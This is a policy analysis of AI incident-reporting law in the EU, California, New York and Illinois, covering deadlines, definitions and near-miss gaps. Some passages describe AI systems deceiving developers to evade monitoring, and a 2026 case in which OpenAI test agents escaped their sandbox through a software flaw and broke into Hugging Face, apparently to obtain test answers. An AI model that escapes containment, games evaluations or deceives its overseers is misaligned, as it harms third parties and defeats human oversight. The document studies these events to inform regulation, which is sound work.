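The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73, which is part of Chapter IX, so formally it already applies.

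Article 73 binds almost nobody yet, for two reasons. First, it covers providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not yet apply. Second, Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III rules apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Any commercial system that harms someone in 2026 is already on the market, so its provider is exempt. On this reading, no company owes an Article 73 report before 2 December 2027.

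The exemption can last much longer than that, because one unit secures it for every later unit of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could keep selling it for years without having to report serious incidents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers and their suppliers have no such deadline. Because a redesign ends the exemption, makers of older systems have a small incentive not to change them.

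Deployers' duties, by contrast, are in Section 3 of Chapter III, so the Omnibus postponed them explicitly. Until December 2027, an employer that discovers discrimination in its hiring software has no duty under the AI Act to tell anyone.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, although they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Article 55(1)(c) requires them to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but the Act does not specify a number of days.

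The definition also leaves a gap, because Article 3(49) covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, while Article 55 covers the models inside them. For models, the Commission relies on separate guidelines and on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote and companies may choose to sign. Commitment 9 of the code's safety and security chapter sets out how signatories handle serious incidents.

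The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, notes that signatories must monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents. They must also give users, outside parties and companies that build on the model a clear way to report problems. These outside sources matter because a model's developer often cannot see what happens inside a customer's product.

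The deadlines depend on the harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. Article 73 contains all of these deadlines except the five-day one, which covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The five-day deadline therefore applies to events in which no one has yet died or lost anything physical.

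The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response, and any recommendation to the authorities. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed or were circumvented. They also add any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The OECD's form has no question about failed or circumvented safeguards.

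The provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For example, if a provider learns on 1 March that attackers have stolen its model weights, it must report the theft by 6 March. If it reports on that day and resolves the incident on 10 May, updates are due on 3 April and 1 May, and the final report is due by 9 July. A provider may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, and it must keep the records for at least five years. act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though this could change after a major incident.

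A developer that has not signed the Code must still track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, but it does not commit itself to the five-day limit, the four-weekly updates or the final report. It has to show by some other adequate means that it complies. Under Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, but only the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

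In a dispute, the AI Office would probably measure every provider against the Code, since the Commission has already judged it adequate. A non-signatory that took 40 days to report a death would have trouble explaining why it needed four times as long as its competitors. But a non-signatory could contest the comparison, and it might have a good case if the incident was a cybersecurity breach that caused none of the four harms in Article 3(49).

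### Reports about systems that go to the AI Office

Before the Omnibus, Article 73 reports went to national authorities and Article 55 reports went to the AI Office. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office also receives reports about two kinds of high-risk systems. The first kind runs on a general-purpose model built by the same company as the system, or by another company in the same corporate group. The second kind is part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

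Within the first group, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A bank that built its own general-purpose model and used it to score borrowers could therefore report to a national supervisor.

The deadlines and the duty to investigate stay the same, but the reports go to a different recipient. Ordinarily, they go to the authority in the country where the harm occurred. Under Article 75, they go to the AI Office, which promptly passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland, the AI Office informs the Irish authority, even if everyone harmed lives in Portugal. The AI Office could also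 tell the Portuguese authority, but the new paragraph does not require it to.

Centralising these reports lets one office compare incidents involving the same model across all 27 countries. It also helps because few national authorities will have the expertise to examine a frontier model. The European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office power to inspect premises, order access to AI systems, require companies to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The main worry is whether the office will have enough capacity. The lawmakers required that it be given adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the budget.

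The change of recipient may also change the fine. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a list of breaches, but the list does not include failing to report an incident under Article 73. Each country therefore sets its own fine for that failure, unless the provider has also breached a listed duty, such as the duty to have reporting procedures. The AI Office can impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for any breach by the companies it supervises, listed or not. Two providers that conceal the same kind of incident could therefore face quite different penalties if only one of them built its own model.

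| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four harms, with at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it | A serious incident involving the model; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Reporter | Provider; the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Provider of the model |
| Recipient | Authority of the country where the incident occurred; AI Office for systems under Article 75 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
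| Clock | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories |
| Later reports | A complete report, with no fixed date | For signatories, every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Penalty | Set by each country; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, imposed by the Commission |
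| In practice since | No earlier than 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### One event under both duties

Suppose a frontier developer uses its own model to build a recruitment assistant, which it launches in January 2028. By March, employers in Spain, France and Poland are using it. One of the Spanish employers then finds that the assistant screens out almost every applicant with a North African name.

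The employer informs the developer and the Spanish authority. As the provider of a high-risk system, the developer must report under Article 73 because the assistant has infringed the right to equal treatment on a large scale. It has 15 days to do so, or two if the case counts as a widespread infringement. Because the developer built both the model and the assistant, it reports to the AI Office instead of the three national authorities. The AI Office forwards the information to the developer's home authority in the EU. The Spanish authority already knows from the employer, but the French and Polish authorities may have to wait until someone decides to tell them.

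The developer must also report to the AI Office under Article 55, because the model's outputs led to the rejections. If it has signed the Code, it has 15 days to file this report, regardless of the other report's deadline, and must later explain which inputs and outputs produced the bias and why its safeguards missed it. The office therefore receives two reports on one event, possibly 13 days apart. The first should help it decide whether to take the assistant off the market. The second may show whether other products that run on the model have the same bias, which the developer has no particular reason to address in the first.

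If an independent software company instead built the assistant on the developer's model, that company reports to the Spanish, French and Polish authorities, and the developer must report to the AI Office about the model. The national authorities must notify the Commission. If they cannot get the information they need about the model, they can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office must answer within 30 days. But the developer can report only what it knows, so if neither the employer nor the software company tells it about the rejections, the AI Office may receive three national notifications about the assistant and nothing about the model.

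## California's separate laws for frontier models and companion chatbots

The EU regulates hiring tools and frontier models in one statute. California has separate laws for frontier models and companion chatbots, and neither covers biased hiring tools. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the frontier model law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 and the chatbot law, SB 243, two weeks later. SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to report individual grave incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. SB 243 requires companies whose chatbots can act as friends or partners to send yearly figures to a suicide prevention office.

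### The case for adverse event reporting

SB 53 built on a report that Newsom requested in September 2024, the same month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued for collecting reports of "adverse events", a medical term for harm that occurs during treatment. It did not argue for or against any particular bill.

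They argue that even a perfectly designed safety policy can't prevent every serious harm, so as more people use general-purpose models, the state needs to know what goes wrong in practice. Existing agencies could deal with some of the problems without a new AI law, and the reports would help to identify those that no agency has the power to address.

This reasoning applies best to harm from ordinary use, such as a chatbot hurting its users. It would also apply to the hiring tool, since a civil rights agency could investigate the tool once somebody reported the rejections. The legislature repeated the point almost word for word in SB 53's opening findings, but added a second purpose, to alert the government when frontier models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. The bill's reporting duty mainly serves this second purpose and leaves out most harm from ordinary use.

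Bommasani and colleagues also advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit their goals, and mentioned computing power and number of users as possible measures. The legislature chose computing power and set the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Computing power is a reasonable, if rough, proxy for dangerous capabilities, but a poor measure of how many people a model can hurt. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a companion chatbot whose model falls below the threshold, even if it has 50 million users and harms many of them.

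### Four reportable events

Secondary accounts of SB 53 quote its definition of a critical safety incident in different wordings, because the act contains two definitions. Both are in the enacted text, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition that governs companies' reports, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, covers four kinds of event:

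- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

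Deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

The other definition is in the act's whistleblower protections, in the Labor Code. Its clause on model weights also covers property damage or loss. This wider wording helps determine which employees are protected, since the act protects those whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not widen what a company must report.

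The difference matters most for theft. If attackers copy a frontier model's weights, the developer must report the theft to Cal OES only if it learns that someone has used the stolen model to hurt people. By then, other companies have lost the chance to check their own defences. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft to the AI Office, even if nobody was hurt.

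"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
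- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The legislature also excluded risks arising from information already publicly available in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

It is unclear how much harm has to occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". If a model gives expert help to someone who makes a nerve agent, and the resulting attack kills 12 people, the developer need not report it on a strict reading, because the risk was one of more than 50 casualties and has not materialized. On a looser reading, 12 deaths are enough, because the danger that the act describes has begun to cause harm. The looser reading seems better, because the act requires courts to interpret it liberally and few people would want the state's emergency office to wait for a larger attack, but a cautious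 company lawyer could defend the strict one.

Only the deception clause requires no harm, so a near miss can be reportable only under that clause. The clause is narrow because the model has to deceive its own developer. A model that escapes through a badly configured network without hiding anything would not qualify. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. It omits the deception clause but is right that the bar for reporting is high.

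### What a developer files, and when

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only if the event already fits one of the four clauses that define a critical safety incident.

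The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend it after learning more but doesn't have to, whereas signatories to the EU's Code must follow up with updates and a root cause analysis. A Californian report could therefore be accurate and on time but do little to help prevent the next incident.

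Members of the public can report through the same channel, which the Governor of California (2025) presented as one of the law's main safety measures. But Cal OES must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. A member of the public must also explain why the event qualifies, and an outsider will rarely know how much computing power was used to train a model or whether the model deceived its developer.

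SB 53 also requires periodic reports about risks rather than incidents. A large frontier developer (one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year) must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer communicates in writing. A company may use a powerful model for months before the public can, and its staff may be the only people who see how the model behaves. A summary could mention a dangerous tendency long before any incident, but it covers only the assessments the company has made.

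From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the governor and the legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Under the act, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty is modest compared with the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them. A well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns little revenue could therefore ignore the 15-day deadline without risking this penalty.

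### SB 243 and the yearly count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by having human-like features and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes simple voice assistants in stand-alone speakers and bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. The law applies to any operator that makes a platform available to users in California, whatever the operator's size or the computing power behind its model.

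Whether the companion chatbot law covers general-purpose assistants is open to dispute, but the wording alone favors the reading that it does. The definition depends on what a system is capable of, not on how the company advertises it. Many people talk to general assistants about their private lives, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations can sustain something like a relationship. The exclusion for productivity tools would not help operators of these assistants much, since it covers only bots with no other use. An operator could still argue that the law was never meant for general assistants by citing a California Legislature analysis of the bill, which contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with products that their makers market as companions, such as Replika and Character.ai.

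An operator may let its chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line when they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also disclose that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

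From 1 July 2027, the operator must tell the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department, each year how many crisis referrals its chatbot issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with the user. The report may contain nothing else, and the office posts data from it online. The first figures will cover 2026, so the office will not receive a count that includes referrals from January 2026 until about 18 months later.

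A count of referrals is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many users are distressed and how well the software detects distress. If 10,000 users on each of two platforms express suicidal thoughts once in a year, a platform that detects 90% of these messages will issue 9,000 referrals, while one that detects 30% will issue 3,000. The safer platform will appear to have three times the problem. Readers can't calculate a rate without the number of users or conversations, and a rate would have the same flaw. The count also leaves out every case in which the safeguard failed.

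An earlier version of the bill, described in another California Legislature analysis, would have produced better data. It would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. Counting how often a chatbot raises the subject measures the product's behaviour directly, unlike counting referrals. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the annual report no longer includes the results.

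Anyone injured by an operator's violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal costs, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law sets no fine for a late or missing annual report, and a user would have difficulty proving that the missing report had injured them.

| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Frontier developers | Operators of companion chatbot platforms |
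| Recipient | Cal OES | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of event | None; the report is annual |
| Content | A short account of a single event | A yearly total of referrals and a description of protocols |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Once a year from 1 July 2027 |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary by Cal OES | Data from the reports, on the office's website |
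| Enforcement | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Lawsuits by people whom a violation has injured |

### A suicide under both laws

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer offers a chatbot that runs on its own frontier model. Between January and March 2027, a man in Fresno often tells the chatbot that he wants to die. The software detects this nine times and shows him a crisis line number. On the last night, he uses vaguer language that the software fails to detect, and the chatbot helps him write a farewell note. He kills himself, and his sister finds the conversation and sends it to the company.

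SB 53 almost certainly does not require a report. Nobody tampered with the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. A single death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and the list of dangerous acts includes murder and assault but not encouraging suicide. The family's best argument would be that the developer had lost control of a model that ignored its safety training. The act does not define loss of control, but it refers elsewhere to a model "evading the control" of its developer, which suggests that the term means something closer to escape than to a bad answer. If every answer that broke a developer's rules counted as a loss of control, the clause would cover a large share of chatbot injuries, and the legislature gave no sign of wanting that.

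Many similar deaths would not change the result. If 60 users died in separate cases over a year, the total would exceed 50, but the deaths would not have arisen from a single incident.

SB 243 may apply if the chatbot counts as a companion. The nine referrals would then add nine to the total the company reports in 2028. The conversation on the last night would add nothing, because the chatbot made no referral in it. The published figures would be the same even if the man had called the crisis line and recovered.

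His sister could send an account to Cal OES, which would not have to read it. The family could also sue under SB 243, but it would have to show a violation, and the company would reply that it had maintained a protocol that failed once. It is unclear whether a court would accept that defence. A lawsuit might at least force the company to produce its records, including any similar conversations with other users.

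Neither law therefore requires the company to tell the state that a user has died, what the chatbot wrote, which version of the model wrote it or why the safeguard failed. Another company would need these facts to check its own chatbot for the same weakness, and they are close to what Bommasani and colleagues had in mind when they argued for learning from harm in practice. If the man had lived in Munich and the developer had signed the EU's Code, the developer would probably have had ten days to report the death to the AI Office after learning of the model's part in it.

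### The 2026 plan to widen reportable incidents

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which lists the reportable events.

CalMatters reported that after AI agents escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, advocates of stricter rules wanted a lower threshold that would cover more such incidents. Governor Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), directing California's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and to recommend changes to the law by 16 November.

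The order did not change any reporting duty. It asked the agency to assess several ideas, including auditors based inside the laboratories and a "kill switch" for frontier models. It also asked about extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example. The order did not mention the yearly count required by SB 243.

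The simplest amendment would delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control clause. What must be reported would then depend on how "loss of control" is defined. An agent opening a website outside its instructions is a minor loss of control, while hundreds of agents breaking into another company is a serious one. If both are reportable, Cal OES will receive a great many reports of minor incidents. A workable definition would need a threshold, for example that the model entered someone else's system or kept going after its developer tried to stop it.

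The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency. Newsom released it two days later, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents its recommendations as next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. The recommendations would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who are often the only outsiders with direct knowledge of an incident.

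A 48-hour deadline would match the shortest one in the EU. It makes sense for an agent that may still be active on someone else's servers, since a warning after two weeks would be too late to contain it. But a company knows little after two days, and SB 53 leaves later reports optional, so if the legislature shortens the deadline without requiring a follow-up, the state will get earlier but less detailed reports.

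Other recommendations would give the state information that doesn't depend on a company's own account. Licensed auditors would test models throughout their development and give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News reports. State officials could order a model shut down if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. After each shutdown order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. SB 53 doesn't require such an investigation after an ordinary incident report, though one would be useful there too.

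Accounts differ on which companies the plan would cover. Random Lengths News, a local newspaper whose article closely follows the governor's announcement, describes baseline standards for all AI companies, while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the standards applied to all AI companies, they might cover operators of companion chatbots that run on smaller models.

The plan has no legal force without legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). CalMatters reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the week of the plan's release. The attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 and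 share incident reports with other parts of government, so companies will probably have their lawyers review every sentence of a report. That is harder to do in 48 hours than in 15 days.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it also excludes a single user's suicide and a theft of model weights that injures no one. CalMatters describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as similar to California's.

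A shared definition means companies need to decide only once whether an event is reportable, but the deadlines still differ. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March 2027 would have until about 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California, so New York's deadline would in practice determine how fast the company has to work. If California adopts the 48-hour limit, its deadline will come first.

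The November recommendations could also lead the two states to differ on which incidents must be reported. If California adds loss-of-control incidents that injure no one, New York's definition will stay the same until its own legislature changes it. A developer whose agent broke into another company's servers might then have to tell California within two days but would not have to report it to New York, even if the servers were in Manhattan.

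## Near misses and events without confirmed harm

New York's law, like most of California's and the EU's, is based on the assumption that a dangerous event either causes visible harm or doesn't matter much. But with the rarest and most serious risks, the company that observes the event may never learn what it led to.

If a chatbot gives a user expert help with growing a dangerous virus, the developer can read the conversation in its logs. But any resulting outbreak may begin a year later on another continent, where people may not know that a chatbot was involved. Similarly, a developer can see that someone stole a copy of its model weights but not what the thieves do with it.

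In a hypothetical case where one in 200 such events ends in disaster, a harm-based trigger would leave an average of 199 events unreported before the first disaster. If the developer also learned of only one in four disasters, an average of 799 events would go unreported before the first report, including three disasters. A trigger based on the event itself would produce a report after the first event.

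### A test that does not wait for harm

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, worked out when a country should involve others in responding to an AI incident. They drew on SB 53, the EU AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice and the rules of older fields such as public health, nuclear safety and banking. The result is a flowchart with eight criteria:

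| | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Continue; if the evidence is weak, keep the case open and gather more |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue; no field is excluded, not even the military |
| 3 | Has the event met one of three immediate conditions? | Escalate |
| 4 | Does it belong to a broader pattern? | Assess the related events together |
| 5 | Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? | Escalate |
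| 6 | Does containing its spread require international coordination? | Escalate |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? | Escalate |
| 8 | Has a near miss or hazard revealed a weakness that others may share? | Send an alert |

Escalating means mobilising an international response, while alerting means passing on information or offering help, for instance by warning other developers that a safeguard has failed.

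The third criterion covers events whose results may be unseen. It is met if a model has given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It is also met if someone has stolen the weights of a model that would greatly increase the risk of misuse without its safeguards, and the developer has not confirmed that it has contained the theft. Finally, it is met if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down. SB 53 covers similar events, but generally only if they have resulted in harm.

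Other fields already use triggers of this kind. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments normally assess an outbreak against four questions, such as whether it is serious and whether it is unusual, and must report it if at least two of the answers are yes. They must always report cases of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, without this assessment. The international convention on nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, requires a country to notify others if an accident's radiological consequences could cross a border, even if its effects at home are mild.

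### What the walkthroughs found

Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. For each one, they asked whether and at which step the criteria would have led to escalation, and what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied the details to see when the answer would change.

Researchers found that a reporting regime that waits for confirmed harm is likely to miss stolen model weights and credible weapons threats, or to catch them only after severe damage has spread. Both SB 53 and the EU AI Act have this weakness.

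Both laws also treat each incident separately, so neither has a rule for related events that each fall below the threshold. One of the test cases was a Russian disinformation operation whose "Pravda" network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Chatbots have repeated some of the network's claims as fact. The database lists the operation as four separate incidents. Nothing in any developer's systems revealed the operation, and intelligence analysts and investigative journalists had to connect the four incidents.

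The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, shows what a rule for related events could look like. Under DORA, smaller failures within six months count as one major incident if they appear to share a root cause and together meet the criteria. Suppose the same software fault affects 30,000 of a bank's customers in January, 40,000 in March and 35,000 in May. No single failure passes DORA's threshold of 100,000 customers, but the total of 105,000 does. A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply because the failures might occur at different companies that don't know they are using the same model.

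Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 treats irreversibility alone as a reason to report. The EU AI Act mentions it only for disruption of infrastructure, and SB 53 does not mention it. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring society, including trust in institutions. At each stage they estimate D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). If the developer has permanently lost control, D is 1 from the second stage onward.

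The first decision is based on the worst value of D that fits the early evidence. After a theft of weights, for example, the developer may shut out the intruder within hours, so D could be close to 0 at the first stage. But the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, so D is 1 at the second stage, and the theft counts as irreversible from the first day. This approach follows the argument in environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and the facts are uncertain, it is worth keeping the option to act until more is known. But early evidence about a capable model will often be consistent with a terrible outcome, so officials who always assume the worst may escalate too often.

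Some of the legal thresholds are also hard to apply under time pressure. An engineer can more easily check whether a failure has affected 100,000 people than whether it breaches "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The team recommends agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident happens. The team also found that existing severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm.

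The people who designed the flowchart also tested it, and they used ten hand-picked cases, which can show what types of gap exist but not how often each one matters. Their threshold is meant for international action, so an event below it may still deserve a report to a national regulator. However, Schwab and colleagues found the same three gaps when they mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions: no duty to report near misses, no way to combine related events and no route for irreversible harm.

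### Near misses under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice recognises near misses but has no separate channel for reporting them. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories supply near-miss data as part of their reporting on a serious incident, so if no serious incident occurs, there is no report to include it in. Even when one does occur, signatories can leave the data out of the first report, which has a short deadline, and supply it in a four-weekly update or the final report.

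Suppose a developer's agents escape a test in January and do no damage. If no similar escape follows, the AI Office may never learn of it. Now suppose a similar escape in June shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. If the developer reports the death on 10 June, the office may first read about the January escape in the update due on 8 July. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 August and leaves the near miss for the final report, the office may not learn of it until 19 October.

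A near miss can also reach the AI Office through the documents that signatories give it, which are a framework describing how they manage systemic risks and a report on each model. Signatories update these documents when something material changes. This could be quicker than an incident report, but the provider judges whether a near miss is material, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the provider also has the strongest commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

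If the provider decides which events to report, a regulator can't check its judgment about an event the regulator has never heard of. Two developers could have identical escapes, and both could claim to have followed the Code even if only one reported it. The case for leaving the decision to the provider is that it knows the most about its model and can tell a harmless glitch from a dangerous failure.

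### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on these models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software installation tool, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials.

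Hugging Face detected the intrusion, informed law enforcement and went public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of the problem only after that announcement and disclosed its role on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. OpenAI also notified the AI Office. The office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

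The break-in harmed Hugging Face, so it counts as an incident under the OECD's definitions, but it was only a near miss for the much more serious harms that most reporting laws cover.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the case against SB 53. Three of the law's four clauses require harm on a scale that did not occur, which leaves the one on deception. It has three elements, and all of them must be present:

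- **The model deceived its developer.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it.** This element is probably present. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company.
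- **The event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy, because nobody was injured, the financial loss was limited, and almost any gain in capability raises risk to some extent.

It is reasonable to argue that the last element was met, because the agents had just carried out the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that SB 53 lists. But a break-in at one company is weak evidence of a risk on the scale the law requires. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report. They add that such a test defeats its own purpose, because a company may need a full investigation to find out whether its model deceived it, and reports are supposed to supply the facts for that investigation.

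Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in in the EU depends first on whether it was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, because it caused none of the four harms in the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI has a weaker case for not reporting because it has signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model was reasonably likely to have caused it. Counting from Hugging Face's announcement, the deadline would have been 21 July, though OpenAI could argue that the five days began only when it connected the attack to its own agents.

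The other question is whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it does not exempt real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these rules apply to a model that escapes a supposedly closed environment and affects real systems. OpenAI was running a laboratory test if the developer's intention decides the matter, but if the effect decides it, the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet.

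Legal opinion is divided on whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Andrš (2026) also warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* against assuming that the Act doesn't cover models they never release. Küsters, however, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident was probably exempt because it occurred during testing before release.

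This case is easier than most to bring within the Act because the agents attacked another company and one of the two models had a commercial name, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI could hardly claim that the whole event concerned an unreleased product. The argument for a report would be much weaker if a later escape involved only an internal model, or agents that misbehaved without breaking into anything.

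### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

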